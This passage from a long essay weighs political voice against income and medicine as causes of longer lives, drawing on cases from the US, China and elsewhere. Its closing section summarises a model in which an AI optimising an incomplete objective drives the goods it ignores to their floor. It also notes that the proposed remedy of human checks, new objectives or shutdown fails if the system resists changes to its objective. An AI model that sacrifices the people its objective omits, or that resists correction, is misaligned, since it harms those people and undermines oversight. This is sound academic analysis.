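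Congress also acted more readily on particles than on carbon dioxide. It passed the 1970 Clean Air Act almost unanimously, and within about a year the EPA had set limits on particles and required states to enforce them. A bill to cap national carbon dioxide emissions passed the House narrowly in 2009 but never passed the Senate. Regulation came instead through the courts, after the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Act covers greenhouse gases. Massachusetts could bring the case because rising seas were taking its coastline. Foreigners and future generations benefited from the ruling, but only because an American state had suffered a harm that the Court recognised.

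The ruling led the EPA to find in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare (the "endangerment finding"), and then to set limits for new cars. Its 2015 plan for power stations never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it and in 2022 ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers. Also in 2022, Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy without limiting emissions. It reduced many of these subsidies in 2025.

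This difference may have other causes besides the fact that foreigners and future people cannot vote. A power station can filter out most of its soot at moderate cost, but capturing its carbon dioxide is much more expensive. One country's cuts also do little unless other countries act, so even a government that cared equally about everyone might wait for an agreement. And voters sometimes act for people who have no vote. The European Union has capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, though most of the benefit will go to people outside Europe or not yet born. Concern for others can raise w above zero, but voters weigh it against their own energy bills.

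Federal policy has recently moved against both kinds of regulation, though much further for carbon dioxide. In 2024 the EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles, the most dangerous kind, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In November 2025, under the second Trump administration, the agency asked a federal court to strike down the new limit, which would restore the old one. In January 2026 it said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles when it assesses new rules.

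In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and the vehicle greenhouse gas limits that depended on it. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, the agency argued that the part of the Clean Air Act those limits were based on covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Unlike the dispute over how strict the soot limit should be, the dispute over carbon dioxide is about whether the Act allows the EPA to limit it at all.

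## Cleaner air in China without competitive elections

China is the hardest case for anyone who credits clean air to political voice, because its air improved quickly after 2013 even though the Communist Party faces no competitive national election.

In 2013 fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to reach the narrowest airways, averaged 72 micrograms per cubic metre across 74 major cities. Only three met the national limit of 35. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that average levels fell by more than 60 per cent by 2025, while the economy more than doubled. Comparing the two averages probably exaggerates the improvement, because the 2025 figure of 28 micrograms covers 339 cities, while the 2013 figure covers only the 74 that the government had singled out as key polluters.

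Beijing's own figures do not have this problem. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) gives the city's 2013 average as 89.5 micrograms, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Records Blue Skies on 95.3% of Days in 2025* (2026) gives 27.0 for 2025, a fall of 70 per cent. The 2025 average is still more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline of 5.

China's average PM2.5 concentration was 24.9 micrograms per cubic metre in the first nine months of 2026, 3.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026). But in Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and the surrounding cities, the average rose by 12.1 per cent to 37.0.

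### Targets, closures and inspections

Chinese local officials win promotion partly by meeting targets set in Beijing, and for decades the most important target was economic growth. In September 2013 the central government added demanding targets for air quality. The Beijing region, for example, had to cut fine-particle pollution by 25 per cent by 2017. Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution" in March 2014. Officials closed coal-fired power stations, small boilers and old steelworks, and made other plants install filters. China Research Center's *China's Continued War on Air Pollution* reports that fine-particle pollution fell by 32 per cent on average between 2014 and 2018. The United States needed about twelve years after the 1970 Clean Air Act, and the recession of 1981–82, to achieve a similar reduction, although the American figures include larger particles.

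From 2015 the central government also sent its own inspectors to the provinces. Beijing Youth Daily's *生态环境部：全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降6.2% 1至7月优良天数比例同比增长3.9个百分点* (2026) reports that the inspectors have now covered every mainland province three times, publicised 349 cases and handled more than 380,000 complaints from the public.

Officials who pursued the air targets could harm people in ways the targets did not cover. In the winter of 2017, some northern towns removed coal stoves before the replacement gas heating was working, and families and schools went cold. After this was widely reported, the environment ministry told local governments to let people without gas burn coal again.

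Some of the more recent improvement had little to do with pollution policy. Dialogue Earth's *China's air pollution control enters 'deep water' phase* links it to a long property slump and the growth of clean energy. In 2025, cement output fell by 6.9 per cent, crude steel output by 4.4 per cent and fossil-fuel power generation by 1 per cent. These changes could have cleaned the air even if the government had ignored residents' health. But they came too late to explain the rapid fall in pollution between 2014 and 2018.

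### What the automatic monitors changed

Before the campaign, local governments collected the air quality readings that Beijing used to judge them. They could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number, and nobody checked. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government automated the monitoring network, so readings went to Beijing and the public every hour. Software compared readings from neighbouring monitors and raised an alert when they were inconsistent.

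In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) used the change to estimate how much pollution local officials had been hiding. They studied PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) because the instruments for measuring it stayed the same. They compared readings from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after automation, using a regression discontinuity design with the automation date as the cutoff.

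Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms, more than a third of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The exact size of the deception is less certain. Greenstone and colleagues used satellite and weather data to estimate the true levels before automation, and their estimates were about 24 micrograms above the reported levels.

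Officials had falsified PM10 readings, the numbers that mattered most for their careers. The central government judged cities by an index of several pollutants, and PM10 alone determined its value on more than 90 per cent of days. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide did not clearly change. Underreporting was greatest in poorer and more polluted cities, but it had no clear link to the share of civil servants convicted of corruption. Officials were optimising a proxy for clean air, and they could improve it more easily by changing the readings than by reducing pollution.

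This falsification cannot explain the fall in fine particles after 2013, because the national figures for fine particles began with the automated network. The satellites also recorded less haze from 2011 to 2016. Automation does not prevent all cheating, and Chinese media have reported officials spraying water near monitors to lower the readings.

Even when readings are accurate, officials can still neglect pollutants that have no strict target. After adjusting for weather, Tsinghua University found that fine particles fell by 1.3 micrograms in 2025, while coarser particles rose by 1.1. The rise may not last. Official figures for the first nine months of 2026, not adjusted for weather, imply that coarser particles fell by about 2 micrograms.

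The monitors also informed residents. Online searches for anti-smog face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose 17 to 20 per cent. News coverage of pollution increased at the same time, so the readings may not explain all of the increase in searches. But many people had evidently been protecting themselves less than they would have with better information.

### Smog and public anger

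Residents had begun to doubt the official figures well before the campaign. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing started posting hourly fine-particle readings on Twitter, and these were typically higher than the Chinese ones. Celebrities then spread pollution readings on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In January 2013, hourly readings in parts of Beijing passed 700 micrograms per cubic metre, 20 times the national limit for a yearly average.

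Greenstone and colleagues write that the government tightened its air standards in 2012 and later built the new network partly to "gain public trust". *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes growing discontent and social unrest over polluted air and water, which gave the government a reason to regulate more strictly. Both accounts are plausible, but neither study tests whether public anger caused the campaign.

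People harmed by pollution also had official ways to complain. A national hotline opened in 2006, and the hotline and its website received about 1.86 million complaints between 2017 and 2019. By the end of 2017, every city's environmental bureau had a Weibo account where anyone could complain publicly. Petitioning is a form of political voice, so people in China had some political voice even without competitive elections.

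### An experiment with complaints

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether such complaints reduce pollution. China continuously monitors about 24,600 large plants, which produce more than three-quarters of its industrial emissions, and publishes the readings hourly. Regulators could therefore already see every violation, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

The researchers randomly divided the firms into three groups for eight months in 2020. Whenever a firm in the private group broke a limit, a volunteer complained to the regulator through a direct message, the official website or the hotline, or telephoned the firm. When a firm in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted a complaint on Weibo and tagged the local environmental bureau. The volunteers took no action on violations by the control group. They filed 2,941 complaints in all, with similar wording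 in private and in public.

| | Share of firms | Violations compared with the control group | Sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaints | 5 in 7 | 24% fewer | No clear change |
| Public complaints | 1 in 7 | 62% fewer | 12% lower |

Firms could cut violations this quickly because almost all the large ones already owned the equipment they needed. The researchers joined some inspections and learned that firms sometimes switched this equipment off to save energy.

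Regulators might have shifted their attention to the firms that received complaints and neglected the rest. To check this, Buntaine and colleagues assigned 95 per cent of firms to receive complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. There was no clear evidence that firms in the control group polluted more in the 95 per cent cities. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5 per cent lower in those cities, though this estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest threshold commonly used.

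### Why public complaints did more

Regulators learned nothing new about emissions from the complaints, so public posts must have worked by changing what regulators stood to lose. Staff at two environmental bureaus told the researchers that local leaders wanted them to go easy on important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end an official's career. As a result, regulators enforced the rules strictly only once residents were visibly angry.

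Publicity could change an official's decision even when residents are equally sick. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator would lose 2 points of favour with the mayor by punishing a factory and 100 points if there were a protest. If a private complaint signals a 1 per cent chance of protest, the expected loss from ignoring it is 1 point, so the regulator leaves the factory alone. If a public post raises the chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss rises to 4 points, so the regulator acts. In the factory model, w rises with the number of people watching.

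A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Regulators were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to these posts, from a base of 15.5 per cent, and over 60 per cent more likely to provide evidence of an on-site inspection or audit.

It is less certain that fear of protest was the reason. Ten likes are a weak sign of a coming protest, and a bureau might answer a visible complaint simply to avoid looking negligent. The researchers also found that bureau chiefs responded more strongly to public complaints in the last three years of their five-year terms, when promotion is closer. That shows concern for their careers, which could come from fear of protest or from fear of looking negligent.

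Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Firms that sell finished goods, which might worry more about their reputation, did not react more than others. The posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints. In some private messages, volunteers threatened to go to higher officials, but this made no clear difference to how regulators responded.

### Two ways to read the Chinese case

On one reading, rulers can serve people who have no power to remove them. Pollution makes workers less productive, and smog embarrasses a government that wants international prestige. Fear of unrest could also lead rulers to clean the air without consulting anyone. National leaders largely drove the campaign, and violations by monitored firms were already falling in 2018 and 2019, before the volunteers began. If this reading is right, an optimiser may protect people who have no control over it, provided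 that their health helps it achieve some other objective.

Others could read the same history as the effect of a weaker kind of voice. Chinese residents could not vote out the national leadership, but they could complain, embarrass local officials and sometimes protest. Fear of unrest supports this reading at least as well as the first, because a ruler who acts out of fear of protest is responding to the people who might protest. Only the motives of growth and prestige are clearly independent of what residents can do.

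The ruler can silence this weaker voice. In early 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog. It had more than 100 million views within days, and censors removed it from Chinese websites about a week after its release. Fine-particle pollution kept falling, so the government's cleanup did not depend on such open debate. But the leadership may have kept cleaning the air because it had seen how many people were angry.

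Rising incomes fit both readings. Better-off residents probably cared more about their health, as the environmental Kuznets curve assumes, but their concern still had to reach officials somehow.

Buntaine and colleagues conclude that governments without elections still face important sources of accountability. Their experiment is strong evidence for this at the local level, where publicity changed how strictly regulators enforced existing rules, but it can't show why national leaders adopted those rules. The volunteers used only channels that the government had approved, so the results may not apply to complaints about the leadership itself.

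Closing one of those channels would provide a better test. Suppose a technical change blocked public complaints in some cities but not others, for reasons unrelated to pollution. Researchers could use the hourly readings and difference-in-differences to compare how firms' violations changed in the two groups. If violations rose in the blocked cities relative to the other cities, local enforcement had depended on voice. If they didn't, targets and inspections from above were probably enough.

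Comparing pollutants could also help show whether a ruler wants healthy workers or is responding to complaints. A ruler concerned with workers' health should act against the most harmful pollutants, even if people don't notice them, whereas responding to complaints should mean concentrating on smoke and smells. During the experiment, other citizens filed about 272,000 complaints, mostly about bad odours or dirty water near their homes. Only 5,478 concerned violations by the monitored firms.

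Volatile organic compounds are mostly invisible gases that help form ozone and fine particles. China's government aimed to cut emissions of these gases by at least 10 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but Dialogue Earth reports that emissions had risen by 7.9 per cent by 2024. Weak public pressure could explain the rise, but so could the difficulty of regulating millions of petrol cars.

Historians would need records of what the leadership discussed between 2011 and 2013 to learn why the national campaign began. The explanation based on political voice would be stronger if the strictest targets went to the cities with the most protests rather than to those where pollution did the most damage to health or output.

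## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. For cases with several studies, it gives the result that bears most directly on political voice.

| Case | Who gained voice | What changed | Was income held constant? | Size of the effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage, United States | Women | Health spending, child deaths | Partly, by comparing states in the same years | Child deaths 8–15% lower | Wages and doctor numbers were already rising before suffrage |
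| Victorian towns | Middle-class men, then poor men | Spending on public goods such as sewers | Yes, using measures of local wealth | Spending rose until half of men could vote, then fell by up to 25% | Nobody has linked the franchise directly to deaths |
| Voting Rights Act | Black southerners, later language minorities | State aid, deaths | No; incomes rose too, possibly because of the Act | Black infant deaths 17.5% lower after 1965 | Hospitals desegregated in the same years |
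| Electronic voting, Brazil | Voters who struggled to read and write | Health spending, birthweight | Largely; output and poverty did not follow the same pattern | Health's share of state budgets up by about a third | Only 27 states, and counting became more honest |
| Coal mines, United States | Union miners | Deaths, serious injuries | Partly; same industry and years, but no data on pay | Deaths 65% lower than in similar non-union mines | Mines did not unionise at random |
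| Clean Air Act, United States | No new group; voters pressed Congress | Particles, infant deaths | Yes, for the effect of the limits | About 1,300 fewer infant deaths in 1972 | Only historical evidence links voters to the law |
| Air pollution, China | Residents who complained in public | Violations by large plants | Yes, by random assignment | 62% fewer violations | Does not explain the national campaign |

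None of the cases combines a nearly random change in political voice with a reliable count of deaths. The Chinese experiment assigned complaints at random but measured violations rather than illnesses. The American air study counted infant deaths, but the counties it compared differed in their pollution limits, not their voting rights. The 1975 extension of the Voting Rights Act comes closest, though most of the newly covered counties were in two states.

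### When voice worked

Political voice had the most effect where the people harmed were the ones applying the pressure, and where the decision-maker needed something from them, such as votes, labour or public order. There also had to be a known remedy and someone able to pay for it.

Once poor men could vote in Victorian towns, the remaining obstacle was money. They lived with the worst drains and councillors wanted their support, but paying for a sewer could take money they needed for food. Black southerners were poor too, but state governments provided much of the money for their local services. In Brazil, states found money for health by cutting other spending.

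American women's votes had no measurable benefit for mothers in childbirth until sulfa drugs gave doctors a remedy. The campaign against tuberculosis had public support and money, but most of its measures didn't work. Coal miners' unions had the right to inspect mines in the 1970s, but perhaps too few trained people to use it well. Knowledge alone was not enough either. Szreter writes that Victorian officials publicised urban death rates so effectively that the middle and upper classes knew how deadly their towns were, yet most councils took decades to act.

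Congress let its programme for mothers and infants lapse after politicians stopped fearing that women would vote as a bloc and so no longer needed to please them in particular. Chinese regulators likewise had less to lose from ignoring a private complaint than a public one. Most of the people carbon dioxide will harm cannot vote in the country that emits it.

Some results don't fit these conditions. Black children in the South gained schooling although most of their mothers could not vote, because they shared a county budget with people who could. The conditions also don't explain why deaths rose among older white people after the 1975 extension.

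Because the conditions come from the same seven cases they are supposed to explain, fitting those cases is only weak evidence that they are right. Comparisons across countries are a partly independent check. If the conditions are right, becoming a democracy should save many lives in some countries and few in others, and the average effect could be small.

### Income and life expectancy across countries

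Preston's curve implied that rising income produced only a small part of the gain in life expectancy in the mid-twentieth century. The best-known reply is *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, who studied about fifty developing countries between 1960 and 1990. Because health also affects income, they looked for changes in income with outside causes, such as shifts in export prices. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in income cuts infant mortality by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. By their calculation, slow growth in the 1980s caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone.

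An effect of that size matters, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained. *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross 2006) reports that infant mortality in the average country fell by almost half between 1970 and 2000. At the middle of Pritchett and Summers' range, doubling income reduces infant deaths by about 19 per cent, so income would have to rise tenfold to halve them on its own.

Easterlin goes further and argues that longer life was not a by-product of growth at all. He dates the start of rapid gains in life expectancy to about 1893 in France, 1923 in Japan, 1940 in Brazil and 1945 in India. With England and Sweden included, all six countries began these gains within about seventy years of one another, although they began modern economic growth over a span of about 170 years. We would expect this if methods of controlling disease spread faster than industry did. In sub-Saharan Africa,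 life expectancy rose from 46 to 53 years between the early 1970s and the early 1990s while income per head fell by about a tenth.

Easterlin also estimates that a poor country can greatly improve life expectancy by spending no more than about 2 per cent of GDP, whereas growth requires investment of 15 to 20 per cent. He concedes that growth makes public health programmes easier to fund.

Evidence that income growth did not produce a benefit does not by itself show that political voice did. The health successes Easterlin cites include colonial programmes in Taiwan and Korea, whose rulers did not answer to local voters. They also include Communist China, where life expectancy rose from about 40 in the early 1950s to 60 by the late 1960s, at an income lower than Western Europe's in 1820. In the 1980s, Chinese incomes grew very quickly, but market reforms made it harder for villages to tax farmers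 for vaccination and basic care, and child mortality fell more slowly than before.

### Sen's argument about famine

During those decades, China also had the deadliest famine on record, which killed tens of millions of people around 1960. The economist Amartya Sen contrasted this with India, which has had no famine on that scale since independence. He argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press.

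Sen gave two reasons, which Ross quotes. Famines kill millions but "they don't kill the rulers", so leaders who face no elections or open criticism can let one happen without facing consequences. The press also brings news of hunger from remote areas, including facts that officials would rather hide. In China, local officials had exaggerated harvests to their superiors, much as later officials understated air pollution.

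Critics dispute both Sen's claim that functioning democracies avoid famine and his explanation for it. The political scientist Olivier Rubin (2009) points to food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in the 1960s, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises were too small to count as famines, or that the democracies were not yet functioning well, but excluding every counterexample this way would make the claim true by definition. Most countries without free elections also avoid famine in most years, so elections cannot be the only protection.

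Sen never claimed that democracy prevents ordinary hunger. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. The conditions that helped voice in the seven cases suggest why democracy would do more to prevent famine than ordinary hunger. Famine is easy to see, and governments know how to relieve it by providing food or paid public work for a limited period. Chronic malnutrition gets less news coverage and takes years of spending to reduce.

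### Does democracy lower death rates?

In one set of comparisons, dictatorships had 58.8 infant deaths per thousand births and democracies had 22.6, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025), a review of the research. Much of this gap reflects other differences, such as wealth. Ross reports that the same researchers estimated the effect of democracy itself at 4.6 deaths per thousand.

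Ross thinks democracy's true effect on child mortality is close to zero. Earlier researchers had compared countries without allowing for lasting differences between them or for the worldwide fall in child deaths. They had also left out many dictatorships that published little data, which tended to be the more successful ones. Between 1970 and 2000, child mortality fell by 47 per cent in the 26 autocracies with the least data, compared with 39 per cent in the other 54.

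Ross filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which made up 18 per cent of his data, and compared changes within 168 countries. With this method, he found that democracy had little or no effect. In 44 countries that made a single clear transition to democracy, infant mortality fell by 10.7 per cent in the five years before it and by 7.4 per cent in the five years after. He accepts that democracies spend more on health, but suggests that much of the money helps middle-class families who would otherwise have paid for private care. If so, poor people's votes did not determine who received the services.

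Five years may be too short to detect an effect. Democracy Action Lab cites a study of infant mortality from 1800 to 2015 which found that two-thirds of the benefit of political liberalisation came within 30 years. The political scientists John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro (2012), quoted by The Society Pages, agree with Ross that a country's current form of government has no robust link to infant mortality, but find that a long democratic history does. Ross also tested this, using each country's years of democracy since 1900, and found no link. A slow effect is also hard to separate from other changes in a country over 30 years.

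The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where the economist Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation. Infant mortality fell by about 12 per cent, according to Democracy Action Lab. It did not fall where dictators held fraudulent multiparty elections, or where a new leader took over without democratisation. An abstract of the study on DemocracySpot puts the fall at 18 per cent and attributes it to better health services rather than rising incomes. It also reports that babies of disadvantaged mothers gained most. A 2026 study by Carmen Jacqueline Ho, Marie Christelle Mabeu and Roland Pongou, summarised by PoliSciData, likewise finds that democracy in Africa narrowed the gap in infant health, so the benefits there did not all go to the middle class.

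Ross's later paper with Ramos and Flores, *Where has democracy helped the poor?* (2020), found that democracy had an average effect near zero on child deaths across 61 transitions, but countries differed widely. Child deaths fell in 21 countries, rose in 8 and did not clearly change in 32. We would expect this pattern if voice saves lives only under certain conditions, but also if transitions happened to coincide with unrelated events that affected child deaths.

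Adults may gain more from democracy than children do. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democracies with weighted averages of 55 that remained autocracies. After ten years, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effects of HIV, was 3 per cent higher in the new democracies. For someone who could expect to live another 55 years, that is about 20 months.

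Bollyky and colleagues also found that a country's accumulated experience of democracy accounted for 22 per cent of the variation over time in deaths from heart disease and stroke, compared with 12 per cent for GDP per head. For malaria and similar diseases, it accounted for only about 4 per cent. They suggest this is because foreign donors pay for programmes against malaria and childhood infections even in autocracies, whereas treating high blood pressure requires a government to maintain clinics for years. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, for example, added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 with little democracy and a great deal of aid, which suggests that donors can replace voters as the source of both money and pressure.

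Bollyky and colleagues measured countries' accumulated experience of democracy. When they removed free and fair elections from the measure, its link to deaths from heart disease was no longer statistically significant. Removing any other part, such as free expression, made no significant difference. But the measure grows with every year of democracy, so it may also pick up other things that build up slowly, such as medical training.

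Newer methods produce smaller estimates. In *Revisiting the effect of democracy on population health*, Vu (2025) first estimated that democratisation lengthened lives by 6.6 per cent. The estimate fell to 1.4 per cent after he adjusted for income and trade, and to 0.7 per cent, or about five months on a life of 60 years, after he also allowed global events, such as epidemics and new medicines, to affect each country differently. This last figure is an average, and the effect differs greatly between countries.

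If democracy makes countries richer, adjusting for income could hide part of its benefit. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that democracy raises GDP per head by about 20 per cent in the long run, apparently through investment, schooling and health. Pritchett and Summers' figures imply that this extra income would cut infant deaths by a further 4 to 7 per cent. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) finds that democracy slowed growth in recent decades, which Narita thinks was due to populism and trade barriers. Both papers could be right about different periods. Narita also finds that democracy slowed the growth of carbon dioxide emissions, though this might be due to slower economic growth rather than voters' concern for the climate.

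### Growth as a source of voice

Economic growth may also have strengthened political voice. Workers gathered in factories and mines could organise more easily than weavers working at home. Schools taught people to read newspapers and write petitions. Employers who needed more labour had more to lose from a strike.

In 1959 the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared (2008) followed the same countries over time and found that those whose incomes grew faster did not become more democratic. Income and democracy may therefore share older causes. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) had argued that wealth helps democracies survive but does not create them. Neither result rules out a slower process, in which industrialization changes what workers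 can demand over a century.

Even if growth did create political voice, the estimates from the better natural experiments would still hold. Brazil's cutoff of 40,500 voters, for instance, did not depend on how fast a town was growing. But growth would deserve some of the credit for the gains that voice brought. A historian who says growth lengthened lives and one who says voters did could then both be right, because growth would have led to voice, and voice to longer lives.

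Growth can also save lives where people have little political voice. Ross notes that infant mortality fell by an average of 82 per cent between 1970 and 2000 in six oil-rich autocracies, compared with 43 per cent in other autocracies. Their governments could afford clinics and clean water without giving up much else. These states are a serious problem for the view that the benefits of wealth always depend on political voice.

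### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, elites could not simply buy off the poor with promises of higher wages or welfare, because the poor could not trust them to keep those promises once the danger of revolt had passed.

Suppose the rich can give up at most 10 units of income a year, and the poor can revolt in one year out of five. A successful revolt would bring the poor 5 units a year, or 100 over 20 years. If the rich stay in power, they will pay only in years when the poor can revolt. In such a year, the poor can expect 10 units now and 10 in about one of every five later years. That totals about 48, less than the 100 from a revolt, so they revolt. The rich could promise 6 a year, but would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. If the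 poor can vote, they can impose a tax of 6 a year themselves. That is worth 120 to them, so they have no reason to revolt, and the rich keep most of what they have.

The British Reform Act of 1832 fits this account fairly well. It followed a revolution in France and the Swing riots, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines and burned barns. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

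The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that elites could have extended the vote without facing any threat, because a small electorate encourages politicians to buy support with favours. Suppose only ten rich men can vote, and the government has 100 units to spend. It could build a sewer worth 12 to each of them, but a candidate who promises the sewer will lose to one who promises about 16.7 each to six of the ten. Nobody knows which six will be chosen next time, so each man expects 10 on average, which is less than the sewer is worth to him. If 100 men can vote, a candidate has to divide the money among at least 51 of them, giving each about 2. The candidate who promises the sewer now wins, and the original ten voters are better off than when only they could vote.

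In this account, reform came when it did partly because crowded cities made sewers and clean water more valuable, even to the rich. Evidence from Victorian towns only partly supports this, since Chapman found that spending fell once more than half of men could vote. The towns are a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's account because their councils could not pay welfare. National taxes and benefits would be a better test.

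Neither account fits women's suffrage easily. Few politicians feared that women would start a revolution, and women gained the vote after most men already had it. The need for women's labour may have helped them win it. Arnsbarger (2023) notes that fifteen American states gave women full or presidential voting rights between 1917 and 1919, while women were doing war work. In a government survey, 77 per cent of manufacturers rated women's work as satisfactory as men's or better. But the suffrage movement had been campaigning for decades, so the timing alone does not show that war work won the vote.

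How much credit political voice deserves also depends on which of these theories is right. If fear of revolt produced reform, poor people had political influence before they had votes, and studies that start with a voting law leave that influence out. If elites reformed because cities had made public goods more valuable, growth deserves more of the credit.

### How much of the gain came from voice

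The case studies support only a modest figure for the contribution of political voice. Miller estimates that women's suffrage accounted for nearly 10 per cent of the fall in American child mortality between 1900 and 1930. This is the only estimate among the seven cases of how much an extension of the vote contributed to a long national decline in deaths. The Clean Air Act may have saved the lives of 1,300 infants in 1972, equal to about 2 per cent of the infant deaths in the United States that year. The other percentages in the table cannot be added to these, because they describe different outcomes in different groups of people.

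Miller's estimate of a tenth covers only the effect of adding women's votes, not of political voice as a whole. Because it comes from comparing states, it also excludes the effect of any federal law that applied in all of them.

If voice, knowledge and income multiply one another, the share of the gain credited to voice also depends on whether it rises first or last, as in the factory example. Suppose the health of a population is the product of the three, and each doubles from 1 to 2. Health then rises from 1 to 8, a gain of 7. Doubling voice first raises health from 1 to 2, which is one-seventh of the gain, while doubling it last raises health from 4 to 8, which is four-sevenths.

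One solution is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives each factor a third. Bollyky and colleagues used this method, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, to divide the variation in death rates among democracy, income and other factors. It divides credit fairly, but it does not predict what would happen if one factor disappeared.

There is some evidence that the factors multiply. Sulfa drugs seem to have saved more mothers in states where women had gained the vote early. Easterlin argues that income did little for life expectancy in the early nineteenth century, because growth drew people into unhealthy cities, and that it helped much more once people knew how to control disease there. But the oil-rich autocracies and Communist China gained from wealth or medicine without political voice, which would be impossible if the factors strictly multiplied.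 Voice probably increases the benefits of wealth and medicine but isn't essential to all of them.

Most of the seven cases measure what happened when people who already had some influence, or whose neighbours did, gained a little more. None of the seven measures what happens when people lose all political voice while wealth and medical knowledge remain. In the example, the loss from removing voice in this way would be much larger than the gain from adding voice first, so Miller's tenth cannot be used to estimate that loss.

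## AI systems that leave costs out of their objective

There is no historical record of a powerful AI system that answers to none of the people it harms, so the argument about such systems starts from a mathematical model. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values several goods and always prefers more of each. All the goods draw on the same limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person has to work through an AI system whose objective can include only some of the goods. Each good has a floor below which it cannot fall.

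They prove that if the system's optimisation settles at a final state, every good missing from its objective will be at its floor. If an omitted good were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly without doing worse on its objective, then use the freed resources to increase a good that the objective includes. It would therefore not have finished optimising.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and wellbeing out of the system's objective. The table shows one path the system could take, with invented starting values and floors of zero.

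| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. The loss comes later, mostly near the end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the damage has no limit. Suppose that pushing any good far enough, up or down, always leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Then total value can fall below any given level, provided an omitted good can fall far enough.

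Neth thinks this condition misses what matters, because omitted goods may have minimum levels high enough to prevent disaster. The condition also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do harm in those cases too. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. It always ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People end up worse off if they began with 3 units of each, but slightly better off if they began with 2 of each.

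He proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best achievable world has at least one omitted good above its floor, so maximising the proxy can never reach that world. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted good is above its floor today, and any achievable world with that good at its floor would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than no optimisation at all. Actual Balance is plausible for health and output, since few people would accept the lowest possible level of health in exchange for any amount of production. But it concerns only the end point of optimisation, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

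Real economies also differ from the model in ways that help to explain the growth record. Technology keeps expanding the available resources, whereas the model holds them fixed. The model also assumes that providing more of any good always uses up resources, but improving workers' health can increase output. A system that maximised only output would protect health only as far as doing so raised output, so it would have no reason to treat a retired miner's black lung.

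### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that a person check the state of the world at regular intervals, then either give the system a new objective or switch it off. In the platform example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement, where a little effort adds the most value. They would stop once all four goods reached 5, because no further trade could raise the total. If they did not check until revenue had reached 7.1, they would already have lost more than they had gained.

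The remedy guarantees improvement only under demanding conditions. The system must not waste goods left out of its objective for almost no gain. If it might, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not prevent them from changing its objective.

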